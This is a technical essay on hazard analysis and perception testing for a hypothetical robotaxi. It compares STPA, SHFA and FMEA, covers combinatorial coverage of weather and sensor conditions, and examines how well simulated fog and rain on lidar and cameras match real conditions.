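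The analysis depends heavily on a list of the vehicle's possible hazardous behaviours, which Graubohm and colleagues draw up after defining the hazard and before identifying unsafe actions. The list has two entries: the vehicle fails to stop for a pedestrian in its lane, or it leaves its lane towards one. If analysts forget a behaviour, they will also miss the unsafe actions, scenarios and conditions that lead to it. The list does not cover a robotaxi that pulls away while someone is standing in front of it. Graubohm and colleagues leave open whether the method works for larger analyses and how to check that an STPA was thorough enough.

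### Starting from a driving scene

Zhu's method, scenario-based hazard and fault analysis (SHFA), grew out of a 2022 paper with Philipp and colleagues. Analysts take a short driving scene and divide it into phases by the vehicle's intended manoeuvre, such as following its lane at a constant speed. A look-up table then lists the ways each manoeuvre could go wrong. For each hazardous deviation, the analysts fill in a matrix whose rows are elements of the scene and whose columns are vehicle functions. In each cell, they ask whether that element could disturb that function and cause the deviation.

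In Zhu's example, the vehicle passes a cyclist who has paused at the edge of the lane, and the hazardous manoeuvre is an unnecessary stop. The slope of the road could cause this by making the radar detect an object that isn't there. The cyclist's clothes might hardly stand out from the background, so the camera detects him too late. Or the planner could misclassify a hand gesture as a signal that he is about to move back into the lane.

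The 2022 paper also standardised the format for recording results. A condition is the presence or absence of something (faded lane markings), a behaviour (a child runs out from behind a car) or an interaction (snow covers the road). Each entry lists the first function that the condition is likely to disturb. If a vehicle brakes hard for a plastic bag, the entry lists sensing, because the planner would probably have acted correctly if perception had recognised the bag.

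Sixteen developers and test engineers applied SHFA to ten scenes from Hamburg in four workshops and found 122 conditions. Sixty involve moving objects, 46 involve temporary changes such as roadworks, and only 20 involve weather, light and the like. Some belong to more than one group. Corruption benchmarks mostly imitate the smallest group. This isn't necessarily a fault, since many of the other conditions challenge the planner, but it limits what a benchmark score can show about the whole vehicle.

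Only 15 of the 122 conditions appeared in more than one scene, so further scenes would probably have produced many new conditions. Zhu sorted all 122 into eight clusters that recur across scenes but, as with WildDash, a complete set of clusters would not imply a complete set of conditions.

### From a condition to a test

A condition can only be tested within a scenario. *Leveraging Triggering Conditions for Efficient Scenario-Based Testing of Automated Vehicles* (Zhu, Philipp and Howar, 2025) illustrates a method for creating one, which Zhu's thesis describes in detail. Developers add one condition to a scenario that the vehicle has already passed. If the vehicle passes a test driving behind a cyclist in dry weather but fails it in rain, the rain is the likely cause. If it failed a new scenario with both rain and a cyclist, they couldn't tell which was the problem.

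Of 192 pairs of conditions and scenarios, 94 met the rules for compatibility. An occluded traffic sign needs a scenario with a traffic sign, and roadworks must not block the path of other vehicles in the scenario.

Zhu then simulated one pair with Apollo, an open-source driving system. An oncoming car pulled into Apollo's lane to overtake a stationary vehicle. When the oncoming car was traveling at 9 m/s, Apollo stopped with 16.3 m to spare, and at 11 m/s, with 5.6 m. When the car kept the higher speed but started 20 m farther away, it was closer to Apollo when it changed lanes, and the two collided. Apollo had perfect information about its surroundings but predicted the lane change too late, so better perception would not have prevented the crash.

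Zhu proposes a similar way to find the cause when a safety driver has to take over on the road. Developers rebuild the scene in simulation from corrected object data. If the vehicle fails again, they should examine the planner, but if it drives safely, perception is the more likely cause. Zhu reconstructed such scenes from Volkswagen's test drives but could not run this check, because the vehicles' original software was no longer available.

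### Sensor faults

These analyses deliberately leave out broken hardware. Graubohm and colleagues discarded 48 of their 103 loss scenarios, mainly because they involved faults in control units or communication networks. Such faults are covered by failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), in which analysts work out how each part of a system can fail and how that would affect the vehicle. ISO 21448 adapts an FMEA-style worksheet to functional insufficiencies, but Zhu, like Graubohm and colleagues, says this version relies on triggering conditions the analysts already know.

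An FMEA for the robotaxi might include these rows:

| Part | Failure | Effect on the data | Similar effect without a fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| Camera | Repeats the last image | A moving pedestrian seems to stand still | None |
| Lidar | Some of its lasers stop working | Gaps in the point cloud | A wet, dark coat reflects too little light |
| Shared clock | Camera and lidar times drift apart | The sensors place the pedestrian in different positions | She moves quickly between the two measurements |
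| Cover heater | Stops working | Condensation blurs the image | Dirt on the cover |

The last column shows why one corruption can be useful in two arguments. Deleting points from a lidar recording can imitate either a broken laser or a dark coat, although these causes occur at different rates.

Both analyses can miss a combination of the two causes. The FMEA team may rate a failed heater as minor because the sensor works without it in dry weather, while the team that looks for triggering conditions assumes a working heater. On a cold, damp morning, the camera could be almost blind although neither team recorded a serious problem. Graubohm and colleagues suggest exploring how to connect the discarded hardware and software failures to functional safety analyses.

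### One branch for the robotaxi

A branch is a single path from a cause to its effect. The robotaxi's developers could trace one for road spray, which visibly degraded point clouds in the A2D2 data. Suppose the robotaxi is driving at 50 km/h after a shower. A van in the next lane throws up a cloud of spray 5 m deep in front of the robotaxi's sensors, and a pedestrian in a dark coat steps off the kerb 30 m ahead.

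| Stage | What happens | How to test it |
|---|---|---|
| Source | The van's tyres lift water from the road | Record how often this happens in the city |
| Propagation | Droplets weaken the lidar pulse and return echoes of their own (backscatter) | Scan a dark target through artificial spray |
| Reception | The lidar keeps only the strongest echo of each pulse, which comes from the droplets | Use a setting that keeps several echoes |
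| Recognition | The network gets few points from the pedestrian and many from the spray | Make the same changes to a clear recording |
| Fusion | The camera image is grey, so nothing confirms the few remaining points and the software discards them | Replace the image with a clear one |
| Decision | The planner brakes too late | Delay the pedestrian's entry in a simulation |

Some invented numbers show how much the density of the spray matters. Let the coat's echo at 30 m have a strength of 2 in clear air, and let it grow with the inverse square of the distance as the car approaches. If the spray absorbs and scatters light at a rate of 0.1 per metre, the cloud leaves e^(−2 × 0.1 × 5), or 37%, of the echo. The droplets' own echo has a strength of 1.2. At 30 m, the coat's echo is only 0.74, so the lidar records the spray instead. The coat's echo becomes the stronger one at the distance R where

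2 × (30 ÷ R)² × 0.37 = 1.2

which gives an R of about 23.5 m. If the detector finds the pedestrian immediately from there, the car can just stop, since it needs about 21 m.

If the spray is twice as dense, the cloud leaves only 14% of the coat's echo and the droplets return 2.4, so the lidar doesn't register the coat until the car is about 10 m away. The car then reaches the pedestrian's path at about 44 km/h.

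The branch shows that the developers' table needs a separate row for spray. The "rain" row doesn't cover it, because spray continues after the rain has stopped. The "lidar data loss" row covers missing points but not the points that spray adds at the wrong distance. A possible remedy is a lidar that keeps several echoes per pulse, which might still register the coat behind the droplets.

A field test by Xing and colleagues provides some evidence for part of this chain. Water on the lidar's cover bent the laser beams and kept the lidar from detecting its target accurately, and the safety driver had to intervene. But that water was on the sensor, so the test doesn't show how much spray in the air would delay a detection.

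### What nobody can trace inside the network

The recognition step is the hardest part of the branch to justify. Engineers can calculate how a droplet scatters light, but Xing and colleagues consider a theoretical analysis of the recognition algorithm impractical. They instead assume that the algorithm relies on features such as texture, colour and shape. A trained network may rely on other features. If it learned to find pedestrians partly by their shadows, for instance, an overcast sky could cause misses that the matrix would not predict.

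The developers can still test for causes from the outside by changing one property of the input at a time. They could take a recording in which the detector missed a pedestrian behind spray and delete only the false points. If the detector then finds her, those points contributed to the miss. If it doesn't, they could restore the missing points on her coat.

These experiments show which changes matter for the tested recordings and network, but not why. They can't rule out that the network depends on a property nobody thought to change. The network may respond differently after retraining, so developers need to repeat the tests.

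### Comparing the methods

| Method | Takes as given | Finds | Effort | Blind spot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ontologies (Xing and colleagues) | Sensor principles and classes of sources | Physical conditions, unusual objects and combinations of them | A matrix for each source; seven sources gave 87 conditions | Sources missing from the ontology |
| Sensor physics (JAMA) | How each sensor measures | Ways in which a signal can degrade | Adapting published models to the vehicle | What the software does with the signal |
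| STPA (Graubohm and colleagues) | Hazards and a control structure | Chains of causes through several components | 103 loss scenarios for one hazard | Hazardous behaviours nobody listed |
| SHFA (Zhu) | Driving scenes | Conditions that affect sensing, planning or acting | About 40 person-hours of workshops, without preparation | Situations that don't occur in the scenes |
| FMEA | A list of parts | Faults and their effects | Grows with the number of parts | Limits of parts that work properly |

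Zhu compares SHFA with FMEA, fault trees, STPA and a related method by Kramer and colleagues. She criticises STPA for giving little guidance on how to draw the control structure and for leaving experts to think up loss scenarios more or less at random. Responding to the 2022 version of this criticism, Graubohm and colleagues accept that the guidance is thin, but argue that this only makes STPA harder to use. In their view, the search is still systematic because it goes through specific causes of specific hazards, and experts can use it to check and extend what they have already found.

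Both sides argue from experience with a method they developed or adapted, and both worked with Volkswagen. Neither had separate teams apply different methods to the same vehicle, so their comparisons don't show which method finds more of the relevant conditions.

Zhu's fourth workshop is the closest thing to an experiment. Six experts used the full SHFA method on one scene and identified 20 conditions. Then, in a session planned for 20 minutes, they used only the matrix of functions, without a scene, and identified 43. This suggests that the preparatory steps may not be worth the time, but the experts had already practiced by then, and nobody tested how many conditions in either set were relevant.

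The robotaxi's developers could run a fairer comparison themselves. Two teams would work independently from the same description of the vehicle and its ODD, one using STPA and the other using the ontologies. The developers would then run track tests of the conditions that only one team had found, to see which ones the other method should have found too.

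## Choosing severities and combinations to test

The list entry "fog" covers everything from light haze to near-zero visibility, and fog can occur with darkness, rain or a dirty lens. The robotaxi's developers have to choose a finite number of tests from these possibilities and then state what share of the possibilities those tests cover.

### A few fixed levels or the whole range

Most corruption benchmarks apply each corruption at three or five preset severities. Passing at the heaviest level is enough if the detector only gets worse as severity rises, but it may not be enough if the robotaxi automatically cleans its sensor covers once they are heavily soiled. Moderate dirt, which doesn't start the cleaning, could then be worse than heavy dirt, and the worst amount might lie between two tested levels.

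Shen, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Assessing Visually-Continuous Corruption Robustness of Neural Networks Relative to Human Performance*, measured how much of the range the preset levels of ImageNet-C leave out. They first needed a common scale, because one setting can have opposite effects on two images. Extra brightness hides objects in a bright photograph and reveals them in a dark one. They used visual information fidelity (VIF), a score for how much of an image's visual information survives the corruption, and defined the visual change as

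Δv = max(0, 1 − VIF)

This is 0 for an untouched image and 1 when nothing recognisable is left. They divided the scale into 40 equal bins and counted a bin as covered if it held at least 20 images. (The published percentages are all multiples of 1/39, so there were probably 39 bins.)

| Corruption | ImageNet-C | Test sets of Shen and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Brightness | 59.0% | 100% |
| Gaussian blur | 56.4% | 97.4% |
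| Frost | 43.6% | 100% |
| Gaussian noise | 43.6% | 87.2% |
| Motion blur | 33.3% | 97.4% |
| Shot noise | 46.2% | 59.0% |

Across the nine corruptions compared, ImageNet-C covered 33% to 59% of the range, while the paper's own sets covered 59% to 100%. Its sets used a fifth as many images because they drew a random setting for each image instead of applying five settings to every image. One weakness of this method is that it rarely produces mild shot noise, because the noise grows exponentially with the setting and the random settings are evenly spread.

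The gaps can change which network looks better. For Gaussian noise, ImageNet-C has almost no images with a Δv below 0.5. The network SIN beats a related one, SIN_IN_IN, on ImageNet-C's images, but the order reverses over the whole range of Δv. In a test with uniform noise, the larger of two related networks was more accurate up to a Δv of about 0.8 and then fell far below the smaller one, a drop that an average wouldn't show. Shen and colleagues report the area under the curve of accuracy against Δv, but the robotaxi's developers would learn more from the curve itself because they need to know the severity at which their detector stops passing.

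The number of severities needed depends on how narrow a weakness the developers want to find. Suppose the detector fails only in a band covering 5% of the severity range. Five fixed levels will probably miss it. Twenty evenly spaced levels can't miss it, while random sampling needs 59 draws for a 95% chance of hitting it at least once (1 − 0.95⁵⁹ ≈ 0.95). A benchmark can make these draws without extra work by giving each of its thousands of images a different severity. With six factors, an even grid of 20 levels each would have 64 million points.

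### Levels in physical units

Δv describes an image, not the weather. The same fog changes a picture of a long avenue more than one of a narrow lane, so no single value of Δv corresponds to the fog limit in the robotaxi's ODD. To compare the tests with the ODD, the developers have to express the severity levels in units measurable on the street.

For fog, the unit is visibility. Meteorologists define it as the distance over which the air reduces a beam of light to 5% of its strength. A beam weakens by e^(−αR) over a distance R, so a visibility V corresponds to

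α = ln 20 ÷ V ≈ 3 ÷ V

This α is the same coefficient that Robo3D uses for simulated lidar fog. The three fog levels in MultiCorrupt convert as follows, at the 21 m that the robotaxi needs to stop:

| Visibility | α per metre | Camera contrast left at 21 m | Lidar echo left at 21 m |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 m | 0.01 | 81% | 66% |
| 150 m | 0.02 | 66% | 43% |
| 50 m | 0.06 | 28% | 8% |

The lidar loses more because its pulse crosses the fog twice. The table assumes that fog weakens visible light and the lidar's infrared light equally, which is roughly true because fog droplets are much larger than either wavelength.

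The choice of unit also affects random sampling. If the developers draw visibilities evenly between 50 and 1,000 m, only 11% of the draws fall below 150 m. If they draw the attenuation coefficient α evenly over the same range of fog, 70% do. They should probably draw α, since the detector's performance depends on how much light the fog removes and is worst in the densest fog.

Some fog effects come without units, such as a simulator's "fog density: 67%". The developers can work out the visibility by placing two identical dark objects in the scene and measuring the contrast C of each against its background:

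α = ln(C₁ ÷ C₂) ÷ (R₂ − R₁)

If the contrast is 0.60 at 20 m and 0.30 at 60 m, α is 0.017 per metre and the visibility is about 173 m. An effect that greys the image equally at all distances gives an α of zero, so it doesn't correspond to any visibility, and the developers can't use it to support a claim about fog in the ODD.

Rain is harder to pin down with one number. Rain rate in millimetres per hour depends on the averaging time, because 10 mm that falls in six minutes is a cloudburst of 100 mm/h but appears as 10 mm in an hourly record. A rain level also needs a stated drop size, since the rate alone doesn't determine it. The robotaxi's other factors need units too:

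| Factor | Possible unit | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Rain | mm/h over one minute, plus drop size | Hourly averages hide short cloudbursts |
| Fog | Visibility in metres | One value can't describe a patchy fog |
| Sensor contamination | Share of the cover that is blocked | A small spot can hide a distant pedestrian |
| Sun glare | Angle between the sun and the camera's axis | Haze and wet roads spread the glare |
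| Ambient light | Lux at the pedestrian's position | Street lamps leave dark gaps |
| Lidar data loss | Share of the expected points missing from a pedestrian at a stated distance | An average over the whole scan hides the loss |

Once each level has a range in physical units, such as 50 to 150 m of visibility for dense fog, developers can count coverage by named level while drawing a new value from the level's range for every image.

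### Counting pairs

Four tests would be enough to include every level of the robotaxi's six factors at least once, but each test contains only one pair of levels for each of the 15 pairs of factors. Four tests therefore contain at most 60 pairs of levels. The table allows 183:

- 3 × 16 = 48 from two factors with four levels each
- 9 × 12 = 108 from a factor with four levels and one with three
- 3 × 9 = 27 from two factors with three levels each

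Kuhn, Dominguez Mendoza and colleagues, in *Combinatorial Coverage Measurement Concepts and Applications*, describe ways to measure how many such combinations a set of tests includes. For combinations of t factors, the most useful measure here is

t-way coverage = t-way combinations of levels in the tests ÷ all valid t-way combinations of levels

With t = 1 this measure is the share of levels tested, and with t = 6 it is the share of the robotaxi's full combinations tested. It works for any set of tests, including one that wasn't designed to cover combinations. Kuhn and colleagues report on a spacecraft project with over 7,000 tests that engineers had chosen by judgement. The tests included every combination of values for 82% of the pairs of variables.

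Most corruption benchmarks degrade one factor at a time, as the robotaxi's 16-test benchmark does. Its clean test covers 15 pairs of levels, and each of the other tests adds five new pairs, because it combines one adverse level with the normal levels of the other five factors. The benchmark therefore covers 90 of the 183 possible pairs, or 49%, but none of the 93 in which both factors are adverse.

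For factors with v levels each, the coverage of such a benchmark is

(1 + t(v − 1)) ÷ vᵗ

A benchmark that varies one factor at a time from a baseline, with four levels per factor, covers 7 of 16 pairs of levels for any two factors (44%) and 10 of 64 triples for any three (16%). Dividing severity more finely adds tests but lowers this coverage. With ten levels, the benchmark covers 19% of pairs.

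One of the missing pairs caused the low-sun accident, in which glare coincided with a dark coat that returned few lidar echoes. The detector passes a test of strong glare alone because the lidar still detects the pedestrian well, and it passes a test of lidar data loss alone because the camera image confirms the few remaining points. It would still have missed the pedestrian in the accident, where both conditions were present.

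### Sixteen tests that include every pair

A set of tests that includes all t-way combinations is called a covering array. For the robotaxi's pairs it needs at least 16 tests, because four levels of rain and four of fog make 16 pairs and a test can contain only one of them. Sixteen are also enough:

| Test | Rain | Fog | Contamination | Glare | Light | Lidar data loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
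| 1 | none | none | clean | none | night | none |
| 2 | none | light | light | strong | day | moderate |
| 3 | none | moderate | moderate | none | dusk | moderate |
| 4 | none | dense | heavy | moderate | dusk | severe |
| 5 | light | none | light | moderate | dusk | moderate |
| 6 | light | light | clean | none | day | severe |
| 7 | light | moderate | heavy | strong | day | none |
| 8 | light | dense | moderate | none | night | severe |
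| 9 | moderate | none | moderate | strong | day | severe |
| 10 | moderate | light | heavy | none | night | moderate |
| 11 | moderate | moderate | clean | moderate | dusk | none |
| 12 | moderate | dense | light | moderate | day | none |
| 13 | heavy | none | heavy | none | day | moderate |
| 14 | heavy | light | moderate | moderate | dusk | none |
| 15 | heavy | moderate | light | none | night | severe |
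| 16 | heavy | dense | clean | strong | dusk | moderate |

These tests include all 181 pairs that can occur. The other two pairs combine night with sun glare, which is impossible. With the same number of tests, the developers can cover half the pairs or all that can occur, depending on the design. Test 9 combines the strong glare and severe lidar data loss that occurred in the low-sun accident.

The one-at-a-time design is still better for finding causes, because a failure in test 16 could come from any of five adverse conditions, and the developers would have to remove them one by one, rerunning the test each time. Combined tests can also hide problems. If the detector fails in any dense fog, it will fail tests 4, 8, 12 and 16 whatever else they contain, and the developers will learn nothing about the other pairs in those tests, although the coverage figure counts them. It makes sense to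 run the single conditions first, fix what fails and then run the pairs.

Developers who combine simulated corruptions also have to apply them in the order in which they affect the light. Suppose fog halves a pixel's brightness and then adds 0.4 for scattered light, and darkness halves the brightness of the whole image. A pixel at 0.2 becomes 0.5 in fog and then 0.25 in the dark. In the reverse order it ends at 0.45, which would put bright daytime fog into a night scene.

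### Projection coverage

One recording of a pair is weak evidence, and some pairs deserve more recordings than others. Cheng, Huang and Yasuoka (2018), in *Quantitative Projection Coverage for Testing ML-enabled Autonomous Systems*, therefore give every level a weight. The number of recordings that a combination needs, w, is normally the product of the weights of its levels. If n is the number of recordings that contain the combination, then

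k-projection coverage = Σ min(n, w) ÷ Σ w

Both sums run over every choice of k factors and every valid combination of their levels. Because of the minimum, a surplus of easy recordings can't make up for a shortage of difficult ones. If every weight is 1, the formula gives the same result as t-way coverage with t = k.

In an example with only fog and ambient light, the developers give dense fog a weight of 3, night a weight of 2 and every other level a weight of 1. Dense fog at night then needs 3 × 2 = 6 recordings, and all 12 pairs together need (1 + 1 + 1 + 3) × (1 + 1 + 2) = 24. If the developers have two recordings of each pair, they have 24 in total and ordinary pair coverage is 100%. But dense fog is short by one recording in daylight, one at dusk and four at night, while the six pairs that need only one recording each have one too many. The surplus recordings don't count, so the projection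 coverage is 18 ÷ 24 = 75%.

Cheng and colleagues built a tool that calculates this figure and picks the combination that would raise it most. In their demonstration, images of traffic varied in six ways, such as the weather and the number of lanes. They started with five images, and the tool added six more, which was enough to cover every possible pair. They also calculate how quickly the task grows. Twenty factors with three levels each have about 3.5 billion full combinations, but only 1,710 pairs and 30,780 triples. (The paper prints 10,260 for the triples, which is a slip.)

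Cheng and colleagues leave the weights to the judgement of domain experts. Developers could base them on how often each condition occurs, but a rare condition may still need many recordings if a failure in it would be deadly.

### Impossible combinations

In the demonstration by Cheng and colleagues, a car cannot drive in the second lane of a one-lane road, so the tool removes that pair from the denominator. The robotaxi's developers can likewise remove the pair of night and sun glare, which leaves 181 pairs and 1,344 full combinations.

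Excluding a pair of adverse conditions as impossible raises the coverage figure without adding a test. If the developers excluded all 93 pairs, their benchmark would reach 100% coverage even though it tests only one condition at a time. They should therefore write down a physical reason for every exclusion, and an assessor should look for a counterexample.

Dense fog and strong sun glare, for instance, can occur together, though the pair sounds impossible, because morning fog can be shallow. If the fog is 10 m deep with a visibility of 50 m, and the sun is 10° above the horizon, the sunlight crosses about 58 m of fog and 3% of it gets through. The dimmed sun is still far brighter than anything else on the street, so the pair belongs in the tests. An exclusion can also stop being valid. If the developers widen the glare row to include oncoming headlights, glare at night becomes common, and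 all 183 pairs are possible again.

A simulator will often run combinations of conditions that can't occur in nature. In *On the Assessment of Sensitivity of Autonomous Vehicle Perception*, Vassilev, Hasan and colleagues (2026) describe one scenario as severe glare from a sun directly ahead, but they give the sun's height as −10°, which is below the horizon and which they elsewhere call night. The minus sign may be a misprint, but if it isn't, the scenario doesn't test perception under real glare.

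### Whether combined conditions do more damage

The rest of that study, from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), contains some of the evidence that combinations matter. Vassilev and colleagues tested how well five object detectors recognized a stop sign as a simulated car approached it at 48 km/h. They combined three levels each of cloud, rain, fog, sun height and sun direction with four levels of sign occlusion, which gives 3⁵ × 4 = 972 scenarios. A second set of 1,056 scenarios had harsher weather and more ways of hiding or altering the sign. The detectors were considered good enough if their average confidence reached 0.75 before the car was 25.55 m from the sign, which is the car's stopping distance on a dry road.

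Fog and a low sun had the greatest effect among the weather settings. For YOLOv8, the detector with the most detailed results, confidence fell as the fog thickened at every degree of occlusion, and occlusion delayed recognition further. Vassilev and colleagues also describe individual scenarios:

| Stop sign | Conditions | Average confidence at 25.55 m | Distance at which it settles above 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|
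| Partly hidden by an ambulance | Clear day | About 0 | 13.5 m |
| Partly hidden by an ambulance | Rain at night | About 0 | 12.5 m |
| Partly hidden by an ambulance | Cloud, rain and fog at night | About 0 | 11–12 m |
| Altered colour and texture | Clear day | 0.40 | 8 m |
| Altered colour and texture | Fog and low sun | 0.02 | 11–12 m |

The ambulance alone made the detectors fail in perfect weather, and bad weather delayed them by only another metre or two. The combined effect was much clearer for the altered sign, where fog and a low sun reduced confidence at the stopping distance to almost zero. Yet the detectors settled earlier in those conditions than on the clear day.

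These cases are a small selection from about 2,000 scenarios, so they show that combinations can do more damage but not how often they do. The fog levels are simulator percentages without a stated visibility, and Vassilev and colleagues acknowledge that the simulator simplifies weather. They also used the dry-road stopping distance in rain, although their example for a human driver gives about twice that distance on wet asphalt. In their two tests with a real car, a person stood in front of the sign and they reported no bad weather, so these tests don't confirm the combined effect.

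Vassilev and colleagues tested every combination, which limited their study because each added factor multiplied the number of scenarios. They suggest random sampling, or a search that starts from the worst scenarios found so far. Another option is a covering array, which includes every pair or triple of values from different factors in at least one scenario. For their first set, covering all pairs would take at least 12 scenarios and covering all triples at least 36, compared with 972 for every combination.

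### How many factors have to coincide

Covering every pair is enough only if no failure needs three or more conditions at once. For conventional software, NIST's *Combinatorial Methods for Trust and Assurance* reports that one or two factors caused most of the failures studied, progressively fewer failures needed three or more, and none or almost none needed more than six. LogiGear Magazine's *Combinatorial Software Testing* cites investigations in which tests of all pairs could have found between 50% and 97% of the faults. NIST concludes that tests of all 4-way to 6-way combinations give very strong assurance, but an older page on the same data, *Number of Interactions Involved in Software Failures*, calls the six studies behind it "certainly not conclusive".

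There is some evidence that testing combinations adds little. Kuhn and colleagues cite an experiment with 128 faults planted in five programs, in which one-at-a-time tests found as many faults as larger test sets that covered all pairs.

But these results come from programs such as web browsers, databases and medical device software. Tutorial slides from SBA Research (2019), a research centre in Vienna, suggest a possible reason why so few factors interact in them. In 7,685 conditions from "if" and "while" statements in aircraft software, the number of variables per condition follows a similar pattern to the number of factors per failure, and programmers rarely write a condition with seven variables. This explanation doesn't apply to a neural network, because it contains no such statements about rain or fog and its output can depend on every pixel.

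Even when the physics is simple, a failure may occur only when four conditions combine. Suppose the robotaxi's camera needs 40% of the normal contrast to detect a pedestrian, and that light fog, light rain, a thin film of dirt and dusk each reduce contrast to 75% of what it would otherwise be. Any two of them leave 56% and any three leave 42%, which is still enough, but all four leave only 32%, and the camera misses her. The camera would pass every test of two or three conditions at these mild levels, although tests at heavier levels would probably reveal its trouble with low contrast.

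Redundant sensors may further increase the number of conditions that must combine to cause a failure. In a vehicle with one camera, glare alone can cause a miss. The robotaxi's lidar removes many of these single causes, so a larger share of the remaining failures will need one condition for each sensor. This is a reason to doubt that the experiment with the five programs applies to a fused detector.

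Sixteen tests can contain at most 320 of the robotaxi's 817 possible triples, and covering all of them takes at least 64 tests. That is a lot for a test track, but a computer processing 20 images per second can run all 1,344 possible combinations on 1,000 images each in about 19 hours. The developers could then find the smallest set of adverse conditions behind each failure and count how many failures need one, two, three or more. If hardly any need more than two, the results would give them a reason to cover only pairs on the track. How realistic the count is depends on how realistic the simulated conditions are.

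## Checking that simulated corruptions match real conditions

The robotaxi's developers can run all 1,344 combinations in less than a day because software adds the fog to clear recordings. But the test covers the "dense fog" level in their table only if the simulated fog affects the detector as real fog would. If real fog would hide a pedestrian from the detector and the simulated fog doesn't, passing the test doesn't show that the detector can find pedestrians in dense fog.

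A simulated corruption can look realistic without matching real conditions closely enough for a detector. Mohamed and Huang (2026), in *A Data Efficiency Study of Synthetic Fog for Object Detection*, built a fog simulator called Clear2Fog, and people preferred its images to those of an established method in 93% of 440 comparisons. Yet detectors trained on this fog and then fine-tuned on real fog in the usual way did worse in real fog than detectors trained only on real fog, because they retained patterns learned from the simulated images. Fine-tuning with a learning rate ten times higher turned this disadvantage into a gain of up to 1.2 points of mAP.

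### Four sources of test data

| Source | Method | What it omits | Ground truth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image filter | Software changes the pixels of a clear image | Distances in the scene, effects on lidar | Exact copy of the clear image's labels |
| Physics-based simulation | Software calculates how the weather changes the light reaching each sensor | Whatever the equations leave out, such as patchy fog | Exact copy of the clear recording's labels |
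| Weather chamber or modified sensor | Engineers make fog or rain in a hall, or put water or dirt on a real sensor | Long distances, traffic, natural light | Measured positions of a few test objects |
| Recorded bad weather | A car drives through it | Places and weather that nobody recorded | Labels by hand, least certain where the weather hides most |

Image filters are the easiest way to simulate corruptions. ImageNet-C's fog filter lays a haze pattern over the picture without accounting for how far away objects are. *A Causally Grounded Taxonomy for Image Degradation Robustness Evaluation* (2026) contrasts such filters with the simulations common in driving research, in which depth and lighting determine what the fog looks like. Ignoring distance makes a large difference. At 50 m visibility, an object 40 m away keeps only about a third as much contrast as one 21 m away.

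A physics-based camera simulation calculates each pixel from the object's distance d and the attenuation coefficient α:

foggy pixel = clear pixel × e^(−αd) + fog brightness × (1 − e^(−αd))

This requires a distance for every pixel. Mohamed and Huang criticise earlier simulators for taking distances from a lidar, whose limited range often left the far part of the scene without fog. Clear2Fog instead estimates the distances from the image with a neural network. It also uses the same α for camera and lidar. If a benchmark added fog to only one of the robotaxi's sensors, the other could detect pedestrians whom real fog would hide from both.

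*FogDrive* (2026) renders whole scenes in a driving simulator, with camera and lidar fog at three calibrated densities. Its first release has no pedestrian labels, so the robotaxi's developers can't use it yet. *FogDrive* also recommends validating any result on real measurements before applying it to real fog.

In a weather chamber, both the fog and the sensor are real. The best-known lidar measurements come from a chamber 30 m long, which covers the 21 m the robotaxi needs to stop but not the 40 m at which its lidar should have detected the pedestrian in the low-sun example. The developers can avoid this limit by modifying the sensor, for instance by spraying muddy water on its cover and driving on an ordinary street, although they then have to label the recordings.

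### Lidar fog step by step

Hahner, Sakaridis and colleagues (2021), in *Fog Simulation on Real LiDAR Point Clouds for 3D Object Detection*, worked out the lidar method that Clear2Fog uses. For an object at distance R₀, the signal that returns through fog has two parts:

P_fog(R) = e^(−2αR₀) × P_clear(R) + P_soft(R)

The first part is the object's weakened echo, as in Robo3D. The second is backscatter, the light that the fog itself returns:

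P_soft(R) = C × P₀ × β × ∫ sin²(πt ÷ 2τ) × e^(−2αr) × ξ(r) ÷ r² dt, where r = R − ct ÷ 2

The integral adds up the light from all the fog that the pulse illuminates between the sensor and the object. The sin² term is the shape of the pulse, which lasts 2τ, and c is the speed of light. P₀ is the pulse's peak power, C is a constant of the sensor, and β is the share of light that the fog scatters back. ξ(r) is the part of the beam that the receiver can detect, which rises from zero next to the sensor to one within 2 m. Fog close to the car contributes the most because of the division by r².

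For every point in a clear-weather recording, the algorithm compares the object's echo with the fog's strongest echo and keeps the stronger of the two, as Robo3D does. It finds the fog's strongest echo by calculating the backscatter every 10 cm up to the object. If the fog's echo is stronger, the algorithm moves the point to the distance of that echo, multiplied by a random factor between ½ and 2.

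Suppose the lidar return from a pedestrian's coat 30 m away has an intensity of 50 in clear air. In fog with 50 m visibility (α = 0.06), 2.7% of that intensity remains, which is about 1.4. If the strongest fog echo has an intensity of 2 and comes from 4 m away, the algorithm moves the point to somewhere between 2 and 8 m. The scan then has one fewer point on the pedestrian and a false point just in front of the car.

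Hahner and colleagues found that the fog simulation reproduces a pattern seen in real fog. In one recording, the lidar registered many false points on the open side and few on the side where a hill blocked the view, because a nearby solid object usually returns a stronger echo than the fog.

Like DRIVE-C, the method gives fog the same density everywhere. It also derives scattering from visibility alone. *Effect of Fog Particle Size Distribution on 3D Object Detection* (2024) calculates scattering from droplet sizes instead. This lowered car detection accuracy by about 10% in a simulation of strong advection fog, which forms when moist air drifts over a cold surface. In moderate fog, the two calculations gave similar results.

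Hahner and colleagues also assumed the same reflectivity for every object, which matters for dark clothing. The algorithm infers the strength of the laser pulse from each point's intensity, so a brighter object gets a stronger fog echo in front of it, although real fog returns the same light whatever stands behind it. In the example, a road sign at 30 m with an intensity of 200 would keep 5.5 in fog, well above a fog echo of 2. But the algorithm raises the fog echo to 8, so it moves the sign's point too. With these settings, a dark coat disappears no sooner than a reflective sign. The robotaxi's developers would have to fix the pulse strength and vary the reflectivity by material.

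### Random point dropout

Some studies use much simpler rules. In *Can BEV Perception Gracefully Degrade under Sensor Failures?*, Zhang, Wang and Zuo (2026) mainly studied sensor failure in detectors that combine camera and lidar data in a bird's-eye view (BEV), a map of the surroundings seen from above. Without any lidar data, the three existing detectors they set out to improve fell to a mean average precision (mAP) of 0.0, while the modified versions reached 32.8 to 34.7.

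The simulated rain deletes lidar points at random and slightly shifts the rest. The simulated fog deletes more points at greater distances and weakens the rest. Both also degrade the camera image.

Simulating fog by deleting lidar points at random can be misleading about when a car will detect someone. Suppose a pedestrian returns 100 points at 15 m and 25 points at 30 m. Deleting half of them at random leaves 50 and about 12, which may be enough for a detection at both distances. Fog that blocks every return from beyond 25 m leaves all 100 points at 15 m but none at 30 m, where the car still has room to brake. Zhang and colleagues' fog rule takes distance into account, but unlike Hahner and colleagues' method, it adds no false points near the car.

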